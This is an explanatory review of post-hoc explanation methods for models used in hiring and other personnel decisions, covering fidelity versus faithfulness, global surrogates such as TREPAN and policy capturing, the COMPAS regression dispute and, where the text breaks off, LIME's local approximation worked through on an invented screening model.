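# Post-hoc explanations and rule-based approximations of complex models in personnel decisions: how they work and how faithful they are

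## Complex models in personnel decisions and what it means to explain them

Employers increasingly use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, hire, promote and dismiss. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow, or belong to vendors who keep their workings secret, so employers use additional software to explain their outputs. An explanation might be a short rule, a chart of the factors behind a score, a statement of what an applicant would have needed to pass, or a paragraph of prose. The methods for producing these explanations vary widely, and so does how accurately the explanations reflect the model's calculation.

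### The decisions and the models

Recital 57 of the European Union's AI Act lists the personnel decisions for which it classes AI systems as high-risk: recruitment and selection, promotion and termination, the allocation of tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of people at work.

Among personnel decisions, the use of complex models is best documented in hiring. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to it for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. According to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the tools on the market screen CVs, score suitability, run online assessments and analyse behaviour, and many employers did not recognise that they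 were using automated decision-making. The European Commission's worked examples for the AI Act include background-check systems that combine employment history, official records and online information and give the recruiter a composite risk score, or only a label of low, medium or high.

Research on such tools is recent. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles Be Met With Machine Learning*, counts nearly 20 studies in the leading journals since 2016. The models score application forms, open-ended assessment answers and recorded video interviews. One study also predicted turnover among schoolteachers from their work histories, and another predicted both turnover and performance among warehouse workers.

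Models made of decision trees are common where the data sit in fixed fields, such as years of experience, test results and past employers. A single tree is a series of questions and is easy to follow. Campion gives the example of predicting turnover by asking whether a candidate has relevant experience, whether it was with only one previous employer, and whether the candidate stayed there a long time. Each yes lowers the predicted chance of leaving. But some models contain many hundreds of trees with many branches each. In gradient boosting, every new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so a single tree means little by itself. Gojob, a temporary staffing agency in France, uses a gradient-boosted model to rank workers for job offers, as Delecraz, Eltarr and Oullier describe in *Transparency and Explainability of a Machine Learning Model* (2022).

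Résumés and job advertisements are text, though, which many systems process with neural networks. The network turns each document into a long list of numbers and scores the pair by how well the two lists fit together. The individual numbers have no names, and nobody chose what they stand for. *Explainable person–job recommendations*, a systematic review of such matching systems (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), cites a 2018 model whose top ten suggestions included 35 to 40% of the true matches in data from the job site Zhaopin. The model's users could not tell why a particular skill mismatch had caused a match to fail. Other systems also use behaviour, such as which vacancies a person browsed or bookmarked.

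Large language models, which take in text and produce text, can do the whole job from a written instruction. A recruiter supplies the résumé and the job description and asks for a yes or no, or a ranking. Tang and colleagues note that the answer can stray from the required format. In 2025, Campion advised against laypeople using these models to score candidates at that stage of the research.

Vendors may supply any of these through an interface that shows the employer little more than a score. Applicants have sued two such vendors, Workday and Eightfold. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses *black box* for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and one that is proprietary. The two call for different remedies, because disclosing a secret formula is enough to explain it if it is short, whereas a neural network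 stays incomprehensible even if its owner publishes all its parameters.

### A model small enough to check

The following screening model is invented; no employer uses it. It has three inputs, each of them 0 or 1. T is 1 if the applicant passed a work test, E is 1 if the applicant has at least five years' experience, and G is 1 if there is a gap in the applicant's employment history. The score is

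$$\text{Score} = 30 + 30T + 20E - 20 \cdot G \cdot (1 - E)$$

and a score of 50 or more earns an interview. Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight different applicants:

| T (passed test) | E (five years' experience) | G (employment gap) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Rejected |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Rejected |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Interview |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | Interview |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Interview |
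| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Rejected |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Interview |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | Interview |

Everyone starts with 30 points. Passing the test adds 30, and five years' experience adds 20. A gap subtracts 20, but only for people without the five years, because (1 − E) is zero for everyone else. The effect of a gap therefore depends on the value of another input. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it causes much of the trouble with explanation methods.

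The yes-or-no outcome is simpler than the score. In the table, a person gets an interview if they have five years' experience (E), or if they passed the test (T) and have no gap. The difference between 50 and 80 doesn't affect the outcome.

An applicant who passed the test, has less than five years' experience, and has a gap (T = 1, E = 0, G = 1) scores 30 + 30 + 0 − 20 = 40. This is ten points short, so the applicant is rejected.

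A model this small can be understood without special software, so we can check any explanation against its true calculation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) took the same approach in *How do I fool you?*, a study of bail decisions. They built their "black box" from readable if-then rules so that they could test separately whether people would trust the model and whether they would trust an explanation of it.

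### Fidelity and faithfulness

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decisions that a separate procedure produces after the model is built. Often the procedure trains a second, simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to reproduce the black box's outputs. An explanation is *global* if it covers the model's behaviour on everyone and *local* if it covers one person's case. For the example model, "E, or T without a gap" is a global explanation, and "under five years' experience, and a gap" is a local one for the rejected applicant. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest local explanations for a decision maker who plans to review every decision, and global ones for vetting a model before it runs without human involvement. An employer choosing a screening tool is closer to the vetting case, while a rejected applicant mostly wants a local explanation.

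The standard measure of an explanation's quality is *fidelity*, the share of cases on which the explanation and the model give the same output. Write f for the model, g for the explanation and D for a set of applicants:

$$\text{Fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{|\{x \in D : g(x) = f(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity as the share of cases in a sample on which the explanation and the model agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani define it as one minus the expected rate of disagreement, which is the same measure taken over a whole population. If the model outputs a score instead of a decision, the average distance between the model's score and the explanation's score can be used instead. Fidelity is not accuracy, because if the model is wrong about an applicant, a high-fidelity explanation has to be wrong about the same applicant.

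Because fidelity is an average, it depends on who is in D. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on 98% of men and 68% of women. If women make up a tenth of the applicants, overall fidelity is 95%, which looks acceptable despite the poor fit for women. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examines this problem and connects it to fairness. When a surrogate tracks the model well for one group and badly for another, the gap between the groups' selection rates under the surrogate may differ from the gap under the model, so the surrogate can look fair when the model is unfair, or the reverse.

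There is a deeper limit, which no choice of applicants removes. Fidelity compares outputs, and two quite different calculations can have the same outputs. *Faithfulness* is the stricter property: a faithful explanation names the factors that the model actually used, in the way the model used them. Suppose that in one employer's applicant pool the people with an employment gap happen to be exactly the people who have taken parental leave: a rule that picks everyone with five years' experience, plus everyone who passed the test and never took parental leave, would agree with the example model on every applicant while naming a fact that the model never receives. Its fidelity is 100%. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the employer screens out parents by design, when the formula contains only the gap. (The effect on parents would be just as real, but a lawyer or an engineer would go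 looking for it in the wrong place.)

Rudin gives a similar case from criminal justice, where a surrogate might cite race to mimic a model that depends only on age and criminal history, because all three correlate. Lakkaraju and Bastani worried more about the reverse, where the model uses a prohibited input such as race but the explanation omits it and reconstructs its effect from other inputs. They proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes measures of faithfulness that penalise leaving out a factor that matters, those that penalise including one that does not, and those that penalise both.

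The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses fidelity, as above, for how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, that is, for faithfulness. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) divides faithfulness into "decision fidelity" and "explanation fidelity", and notes that an explanation can do well on decision fidelity without containing all the features behind the decision. So a claim that a tool explains a hiring model "with 95% fidelity" means little unless the reader knows which quantity was measured and on which applicants.

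### The techniques in the hiring literature

The review by Tang and colleagues is the broadest survey of explanation methods for job matching. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the Chinese database CNKI for work published between 2019 and August 2025, screened 150 articles and kept 85. They sorted 14 techniques by the part of the system each addresses.

Techniques at the input end include ranking features by importance, drawing causal diagrams, and displaying *attention weights*, the numbers some neural networks use to emphasise one part of a text over another. Attention weights are convenient because the network already produces them, but the review cites work in which they were not stable across three independent runs. Techniques in the middle are tied to the model's design, such as tracing a path through a database of linked facts, from a person's skill to a company's need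 to a vacancy. Several of these, such as charts of how developers tuned the model's settings, would be of no use to a rejected applicant.

The remaining four work on the output, and these are the ones closest to what an employer could add to a model it already has:

- LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one case.
- SHAP divides a score among the inputs.
- Counterfactual explanations look for a change to the input that would have reversed the decision.
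- Natural language generation produces a sentence for the reader.

Explanation methods are often combined. One approach in the review computes SHAP values, picks out a leading feature and inserts its name into a template, so that the candidate reads that their project management skills match the job's requirements. That sentence can be no more faithful than the SHAP values behind it, even though it sounds like a reason. The review similarly criticizes a job recommender that used LIME to find its explanatory paths, because the explanations came from similarity between lists of numbers and not from the actual reasoning process.

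*Explainable person–job recommendations* also ranks six families of methods, with counterfactuals first at 0.95 out of 1. This ranking deserves little weight, because each total is the plain average of four scaled metrics that measure different things. One of them, the hit rate, measures the quality of the recommender's job recommendations rather than of the explanations. The others are fidelity, brevity and user trust, and averaging them hides how much fidelity and trust can differ. LIME has the lowest fidelity of the six (0.80) but the highest user trust (1.00), while SHAP shares the highest fidelity (1.00) and has the lowest trust (0.70). LIME still scores well above SHAP overall, 0.91 to 0.79, so a buyer who relied on the total would be choosing a method partly for its persuasiveness.

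The authors did not pre-register their protocol or use a formal tool to assess risk of bias, and they concede that the review's limitations may make the field look more mature than it is. Some of the evidence comes from outside hiring. For example, one reported gain of 18% comes from user studies on data adapted from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The review is a good guide to which techniques researchers have tried, but it offers much weaker evidence of how well they work on real applicants.

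### What an explanation of the model leaves open

The rejected applicant could learn from a faithful explanation that the score would have been 60 without the 20-point deduction for the gap. But the formula can't be used to determine whether people with gaps go on to do the job worse, or whether an employer ought to hold a gap against someone who was ill or caring for a parent.

Personnel psychologists use *validity* to mean how well scores predict job performance, and they usually assess it by correlating scores with a later measure such as supervisor ratings. Campion puts this correlation for machine learning tools at about the level of mental ability tests, 0.20 before statistical corrections and 0.40 after. An uncorrected correlation of 0.20 means that the scores account for about 4% of the variation in measured performance. One measure of fairness is *adverse impact*, a difference in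 passing rates between groups such as men and women. Campion reports that none of the studies he reviewed found that machine learning increased adverse impact, but cautions that a model trained on biased data will reflect the bias.

Gojob's paper shows how the questions differ in practice. Delecraz and colleagues applied SHAP to their matching model and published the average importance of its 14 features, which ranged from 0.008 to 0.855. They withheld the features' names for confidentiality, so outside readers can't tell what the dominant one, Feature 13, represents. They tested fairness separately, with different software, by comparing how often the model gave a positive prediction for applicants who had actually been successful. These rates differed by no more than five percentage points between groups defined by gender, nationality, age and several other traits.

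Neither exercise establishes validity, and even a perfect explanation of the model would not show whether it picks good workers. The model learned from which past applicants got the job, not from how well they did it. The fairness test has the same limit, since it does not count a good worker whom recruiters wrongly turned down as a successful applicant.

Campion argues that machine learning for personnel selection is not a black box. He says that with practically every technique, users can see which variables are scored and how much weight each one carries, and that a manager willing to spend a couple of hours can understand even a list of thousands of words and phrases. That seems broadly right for simpler models when the employer has full access to them. But part of his case for explainability is that scores correlate with other measures and predict outcomes accurately, which is evidence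 of validity rather than explainability. For neural networks, he relies on descriptive labels and SHAP plots, which are themselves post-hoc explanations, so his claim about these models depends on how faithful such explanations are.

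## Rules and trees that imitate the whole model

A global surrogate is usually a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Long before employers had software to explain, personnel psychologists fitted such surrogates to the judgments of people such as clinicians, promotion boards and recruiters. The limits they found also apply to surrogates of software.

### Formulas fitted to human judges

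Psychologists call the practice *policy capturing*. A researcher shows a judge many cases, each described by the same few numbers, and records the judge's rating of each one. Regression then finds the weights b that best reproduce the ratings J from the numbers X:

$$J \approx b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k$$

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described how to approximate a judge's ratings with a weighted sum and warned about the method. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each person, then rated the same people again some days later so that he could measure the judges' consistency. For one judge, the weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings, as close as the judge's own inconsistency allowed. For the other, the correlation was 0.829, and about 18% of the consistent variation in the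 ratings did not fit a weighted sum.

Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine items according to how much each mattered to them. The points from the judge whose ratings the formula reproduced almost perfectly differed from the formula's weights on several items. The less predictable judge's points were much closer to the formula's weights.

In another of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist described an elaborate way of rating sociability, in which some test scales mattered only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman turned this description into a formula, and its results correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

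It would be easy to conclude that the psychologist was really just adding up scores, but Hoffman explained why this doesn't follow. Suppose that a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, where X and Y are positive. They also always equal

$$\sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$$

because the two expressions are the same number. One describes a judge who adds, and the other describes a judge who squares, multiplies and takes a root. No quantity of ratings could tell them apart. Even perfect prediction, Hoffman wrote, would not mean that anyone had discovered the mental process. He took the word *paramorphic* from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a chemist's analysis alone cannot distinguish them. This is the difference between fidelity and faithfulness, applied to people.

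The type of formula also limits what a researcher can find. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments of mental disorder, using formulas that accounted for how widely a patient's scores were scattered. These formulas fitted the judgments better than the linear formula did, and the departures from linearity made psychological sense.

The US Air Force used policy capturing on a large scale. *Selecting a Harem* (Christal, 1967) reports that the Air Force's personnel laboratory had equations that predicted the ratings of officer promotion boards. In the laboratory's largest project, a board of 22 colonels decided what rank of officer each of 3,575 jobs needed, with five members rating each job. The laboratory wanted an equation that could grade all the other officer jobs in the same way. Nobody had recorded what the colonels took into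 account. The researchers spent eight months trying nearly 200 variables and several hundred equations, and settled on nine predictors whose weighted sum correlated about 0.92 with the board's ratings.

That is good enough for grading the remaining jobs but a poor guide to what the colonels were thinking. One of the nine predictors was the rank that the job's supervisor recommended, which the laboratory had deliberately kept from the board. It improved the predictions because supervisors and colonels tended to respond to the same features of a job. This is a counterexample to the fable Christal uses to introduce the method, in which a king is choosing women for a harem and his chief statistician tells the staff that if a characteristic improves their predictions, they may assume the king considered it.

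Fritzsche and Brannick (2002), in *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks*, had 40 recruiters judge either 60 résumés or tidy profiles containing matching information. When recruiters saw profiles, they agreed with one another more, their judgments were easier to predict, and they relied on different information than when they saw résumés. A formula derived from their judgments of profiles therefore did not describe well how they read real résumés.

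Keith (2008), in *Resume screening*, used real résumés for entry-level jobs. Academic achievement best predicted the recruiters' ratings, and the recruiters were poor at identifying how they made their decisions. If Keith tested this by comparing the recruiters' accounts with the fitted formula, as Hoffman did with his judges, then Hoffman's warning applies here too: a mismatch could mean that either the account or the formula is wrong.

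### Building a surrogate for software

With software, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a set of inputs, such as last year's applications, or generate artificial ones.
2. Run each input through the black box and record its output. How the applicant later performed in the job plays no part.
3. Fit a small tree, a rule list or a weighted sum to these pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity on fresh cases.

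In the example model from the first section, T means passing the work test, E means five years' experience and G means an employment gap. Suppose the input set contains each of the eight possible applicants once. A program that builds a rule using only one feature will select experience, because "interview if E = 1" agrees with the model on seven of the eight applicants, or 87.5%. A rule based only on the test or only on the gap would agree on five at most. The experience rule disagrees with the model only by denying an interview to the applicant who passed the test, lacks the experience and has no gap (T = 1, E = 0, G = 0).

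Other simple surrogates do just as well:

| Surrogate | Agrees with the model on | Disagrees over |
|---|---|---|
| Interview if E = 1 | 7 of 8 | T = 1, E = 0, G = 0 |
| Interview if E = 1 or T = 1 | 7 of 8 | T = 1, E = 0, G = 1 |
| Interview if 25 + 30T + 30E − 10G is at least 50 | 7 of 8 | T = 0, E = 1, G = 1 |
| Interview if E = 1, or if T = 1 and G = 0 | 8 of 8 | Nobody |

The top three approximations have the same fidelity but describe the employer's policy in three different ways. Only the weighted sum in the third row includes the gap, and it gets the penalty wrong. It is the best linear fit to the model's scores and accounts for 95% of their variation (R² = 0.95), an excellent result by the usual measure for scores. But it deducts ten points from everyone with a gap, whereas the model deducts 20 points for a gap, and only from people with less than five years' experience. A weighted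 sum can't make the penalty for a gap depend on experience, so it spreads the penalty evenly across everyone with a gap.

The applicant from the first section passed the test but was rejected with a gap and under five years' experience. This applicant would learn from the top rule that the problem was a lack of experience. That explanation is true but incomplete, because it omits that the model would have granted an interview if there had been no gap.

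A single fidelity figure also does not show where the errors are. The rule "interview if E = 1" matches the model on all four experienced applicants and three of the four inexperienced ones, so its fidelity is 100% for one branch and 75% for the other. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying decision trees, attaches an agreement rate of this kind to each branch of a surrogate. For a rejected applicant, the figure for their own branch is more useful than the overall average.

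The cases used to measure fidelity matter even more. Suppose the employer gives the work test only to experienced applicants and people returning after a break. Then nobody in the pool has T = 1, E = 0 and G = 0, and "interview if E = 1" agrees with the model on every applicant. Its measured fidelity is 100%, but the explanation still omits the gap. The employer would discover the problem only after extending the work test to, say, new graduates.

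### TREPAN and the use of invented cases

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network and generates artificial cases where real ones are lacking. It became the model for a lot of later work on rule extraction. TREPAN only needs to run cases through the network and see the outputs, so it can also work on other kinds of black-box model.

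TREPAN starts by replacing the labels on the training data with the network's own outputs. It then grows a tree one question at a time, and chooses where to grow it next by giving each unfinished branch n a priority:

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the branch. If 40% of cases reach a branch that agrees with the network 90% of the time, its priority is 0.04. If only 10% of cases reach another branch but it agrees with the network just 50% of the time, its priority is 0.05, so that branch gets the next question.

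In an ordinary tree-building program, each question divides the remaining cases, so the questions near the bottom are based on only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many additional cases as it needs. For each input, it draws a random value in proportion to how common that value is in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the branch. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined, to choose each question. It stops extending a branch once it is very likely that nearly all the cases there get the same output from the network, and it stops building the tree at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

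The questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For the example model, one such question is whether at least two of these three conditions are true: the applicant passed the test, has five years' experience, and has no gap. The answer to this single question also matches the model's output for seven of the eight applicants.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, none of them about employment. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the data:

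| Task | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 tree | Accuracy: TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Questions: C4.5 | Questions: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

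The trees that imitated a network were more accurate than the trees built directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also contained fewer tests, though individual tests were often longer. They were less impressive as explanations, since on the promoter data the tree and the network disagreed on about one case in seven.

Invented cases would expose the hidden gap. TREPAN draws T, E and G separately, so it would soon produce an applicant with T = 1, E = 0 and G = 0, even if the employer had never seen one, and the disagreement would show up. But drawing each input separately also produces applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with ten years' experience. The network was not trained on such people, yet its outputs for them can still influence which questions go into the tree. The Air Force researchers guarded against the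 same danger when they made up workers for human judges to rate, making sure that nobody had more years of education than their age allowed. None of the judges realised that the workers were fictitious.

State and colleagues estimate the fidelity of some of their rules by sampling 10,000 points evenly from the region that a rule covers. They note that this ignores the correlations between inputs, so the estimate may differ from the rule's fidelity on real people.

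### Résumés and other data with thousands of inputs

The largest of Craven and Shavlik's data sets had 64 inputs. A résumé converted into word counts can have tens of thousands, nearly all of them zero. The word "forklift", for example, may strongly influence a model that screens warehouse workers, but it appears in few résumés, so testing for it separates only a few applicants from the rest. A tree that imitates such a model therefore either grows to hundreds of rules or misses most of what the model does.

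In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) instead build the tree from groups of inputs, which they call *metafeatures*. Their preferred method groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, with each word in exactly one group. A document's value for a group is roughly the share of its words that belong to the group. The surrogate uses these groups, while the black box still uses the individual words. One rule might be that the model favours résumés in which more than 5% of the words belong to a group including "forklift", "pallet" and "loading".

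They compared the two kinds of tree on nine data sets, limiting each tree to five questions per case and therefore to at most 32 rules. Two of the data sets were text and seven recorded behaviour, such as Facebook likes or supermarket purchases, but none were résumés. The black box in the main comparison was a logistic regression, a type of weighted sum that is simple in form but incomprehensible when it has thousands of weights. Grouping raised fidelity by six percentage points on average and helped on eight of the nine data sets. Fidelity rose from 75% to 82% for the Facebook likes, but only from 90.5% to 90.8% for tweets about airlines.

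The exception, which matters for hiring, was the task of picking out news posts about atheism, which made up only 4% of the collection. The word-based tree agreed with the black box on 96% of posts, but a rule that answered "no" to every post would have done nearly as well. Ramon and colleagues therefore also calculate an F-score, which combines the share of the black box's positives that the tree also labels positive with the share of the tree's positives that the black box also labels positive. The word-based tree scored only 33%, and the tree built from groups scored 28%. The same problem arises with a screening tool that passes one applicant in 25, because a rule that rejected everyone would agree with it on 96% of applicants without explaining who gets through.

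The groups are not inputs to the model, so a rule about them can't literally describe how the model calculates its score. Two words in the same group may push the score in opposite directions, and a rule about the group would not show this. Somebody must also decide what each group means, usually by reading its most prominent words. For two of the data sets, experts had drawn up groups in advance. These are easier to interpret, but they gave lower fidelity than the automatic groups on both data sets. On the film-viewing records, they also gave lower fidelity than the individual films.

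Ramon and colleagues also tested stability by repeating the whole procedure on resampled versions of the same data and measuring how much the resulting trees overlapped. For the Facebook likes, two trees shared on average only about 19% of their groups. Using fewer, broader groups made the trees more stable but often somewhat less faithful to the model. An employer who refitted such a surrogate every year might therefore publish different reasons each time, even if the model had hardly changed.

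### How much a small tree leaves out

Small surrogates are easier to read but usually imitate the model less accurately. In the example model, a surrogate that asks one question has 87.5% fidelity. Allowing two questions per applicant doesn't improve this, but allowing three raises it to 100%. Someone who stopped at two because the second question hadn't helped would not find the gap.

Surrogates for real models don't usually reach 100% fidelity at any readable size. State and colleagues fitted trees with at most three questions per person to a gradient-boosted model, which is made of many successive trees, on five data sets about income and credit. Fidelity ranged from 0.767 to 0.983. On the income data it was 0.921, so for about 79 of every 1,000 people, the surrogate would explain an outcome that the model had not given them. State and colleagues point out that a deeper tree would agree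 with the model more often but produce more complicated rules. Ramon and colleagues found the same general pattern when they varied the limit from one to five questions, although the additional questions made little difference on some data sets.

The cases that a surrogate gets wrong may also be the ones that justified using a complex model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a weighted sum to the network's predictions. This surrogate explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a weighted sum fitted directly to them explained 78%. The surrogate therefore matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than a simple model built without it.

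This looks like the opposite of TREPAN's result, where the imitations were more accurate than trees built from the data. Part of the reason is probably that the tree-building programs were short of data and TREPAN could generate more, whereas a weighted sum of a few inputs needs little data. Training the sum on a network's predictions therefore helps less and can reproduce the network's errors. If the network's predictions had been correct on average for every type of person, the best linear copy of the network and the best linear model of the costs would have been the same formula. The gap between 67% and 78% therefore suggests that this network made systematic errors that carried over into the copy. Other networks might show a smaller gap.

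Eshbaugh also trained a network on house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both. But it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the high-income areas, a difference that could not be seen from the fidelity scores. These experiments cover only weighted sums and numerical predictions, not trees or yes-or-no decisions, but the distinction between matching a model and predicting outcomes accurately applies generally. If an employer buys a complex tool because it finds patterns that simpler tools miss, a surrogate used to explain the tool may leave out those patterns.

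### Surrogates that name the wrong factor

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the *Rashomon effect*, in which many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs. The same can happen with surrogates, since a surrogate is itself a model that predicts another model's output.

Using the income data, State and colleagues compared the rules that a small tree trained directly on the data and a small surrogate of the boosted model applied to the same person. Both rules predicted an income above $50,000, and both required a capital gain above a similar threshold (7,055.5 for the tree and 7,073.5 for the surrogate). The tree also required an age over 20, while the surrogate required an education level of no more than 12.5 on the data set's scale. They conclude that the boosted model uses education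 where the tree relies on age.

The comparison doesn't establish that much. The two trees describe different models, so both could be right, and the surrogate shows only that a rule including education can reproduce the boosted model's outputs. The condition also seems to suggest that *less* education leads to a higher predicted income, when it may only mark which side of an earlier split this person fell on.

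With age and education, such a mistake might do little harm, but it is more serious when the factor is race, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula behind them. It fitted a regression to the scores, using race, age, sex, criminal history and later offending. The regression found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher risk score. It was in effect a surrogate, and many readers took it as evidence that COMPAS counts race toward a higher score, although the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race.

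Rudin's example in the first section, of a surrogate that cites race when the model might not, comes from this dispute. Hoffman studied a similar question in 1960 and showed that a variable gets no weight if it is related to the judgments only through another variable in the formula. But this holds only if the formula correctly represents the shape of the other variable's relationship to the judgments.

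An invented example shows what happens otherwise. A screening score gives no points to applicants without experience and 20 points to anyone with five years or more. In one pool, the men have either no experience or ten years, and the women all have five. Now fit a formula with two points per year of experience and ten extra points for being a woman:

| Applicant | Actual score | Fitted formula |
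|---|---|---|
| Man, no experience | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Man, ten years | 20 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Woman, five years | 20 | 2 × 5 + 10 = 20 |

The formula gives the right result for everyone, but it includes a ten-point bonus for women that is not part of the actual score. The actual score stops rising after five years, while the formula's straight line continues to rise, and the bonus makes up the difference.

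Rudin and two colleagues argued that something like this had happened with COMPAS. The scores seemed to fall with age along a curve that ProPublica's regression had not allowed for, and age is correlated with race in the Florida data. After subtracting their estimate of the curve, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

In addition to running the regression, ProPublica's reporters compared the scores with whether defendants were later charged. Among defendants who were not charged with a new offence within two years, 45% of Black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. This comparison does not use a surrogate, so the criticism of the regression does not apply to it. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, which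 is a different standard of fairness. The COMPAS questionnaire also includes questions on topics such as arrests among friends and family, and the answers can carry information about race even though race is not an input.

Rudin seems right that a coefficient for race in a surrogate regression is not evidence that the model takes race as an input. But her own analysis also works from outside the model, using an estimated age curve instead of the real one, so it can show only that race is not *needed* to account for the scores. Neither side had the formula, which would have settled whether race was an input.

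## Approximations around one applicant: LIME, Anchors and rules with a guarantee

A small tree or formula that imitates a model on everyone will differ from the model's output for some people, possibly including a rejected applicant. Local methods try to avoid this by imitating the model only on cases that resemble the applicant's. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that many of these methods share. The software generates variations on one person's data, runs them through the black box, usually gives the closer variations more weight, and fits a simple model to the results. The methods differ mainly in how they generate and weight the variations.

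### How LIME works

The best-known of these methods is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any black box that will answer queries. For a résumé, it goes through four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the résumé, each with a random selection of its words removed.
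2. Run every copy through the model and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, using the presence or absence of each word as the inputs and allowing only a few words, say ten, to count.

The explanation consists of the words that remain after step 4 and their weights. It uses words even if the model turns the résumé into a list of unnamed numbers.

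In symbols, f is the black box, x is the applicant, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. LIME chooses the g that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\text{misfit}(g) + \Omega(g)$$

The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version it is zero for up to K inputs and infinite beyond that, so it acts as a cap on length. The other term measures how badly g fits the model near x:

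$$\text{misfit}(g) = \sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad w(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here z is an altered copy, w(z) is its weight, z′ records which words it kept, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, so that only near-identical copies count when σ is small and almost all copies count when it is large. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a standard statistical shortcut, and then fits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, took under three seconds on a laptop.

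### The neighbourhood sets the answer

The applicant from the first section passed the work test, has less than five years' experience and an employment gap (T = 1, E = 0, G = 1), and scored 40. Suppose LIME makes copies of this applicant in which each of the three values stays the same with probability p and flips otherwise. If p is 0.9, most copies are close to the applicant, while if p is 0.5, all eight possible applicants are equally likely.

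The model deducts 20 points for a gap, but only from people without the experience. A gap therefore lowers the score by 20 points in the share p of copies that keep E = 0 and has no effect in the rest, so its best-fitting weight is the average, −20p. Experience adds 20 points to any copy and also cancels the 20-point deduction in the share p of copies that have a gap, so its weight is 20 + 20p. The test adds 30 points for everyone, so its weight is 30.

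| Probability of keeping each value (p) | Test | Experience | Gap | Fitted score for the applicant (actual: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +30 | +30 | −10 | 45.0 |
| 0.7 | +30 | +34 | −14 | 41.8 |
| 0.9 | +30 | +38 | −18 | 40.2 |

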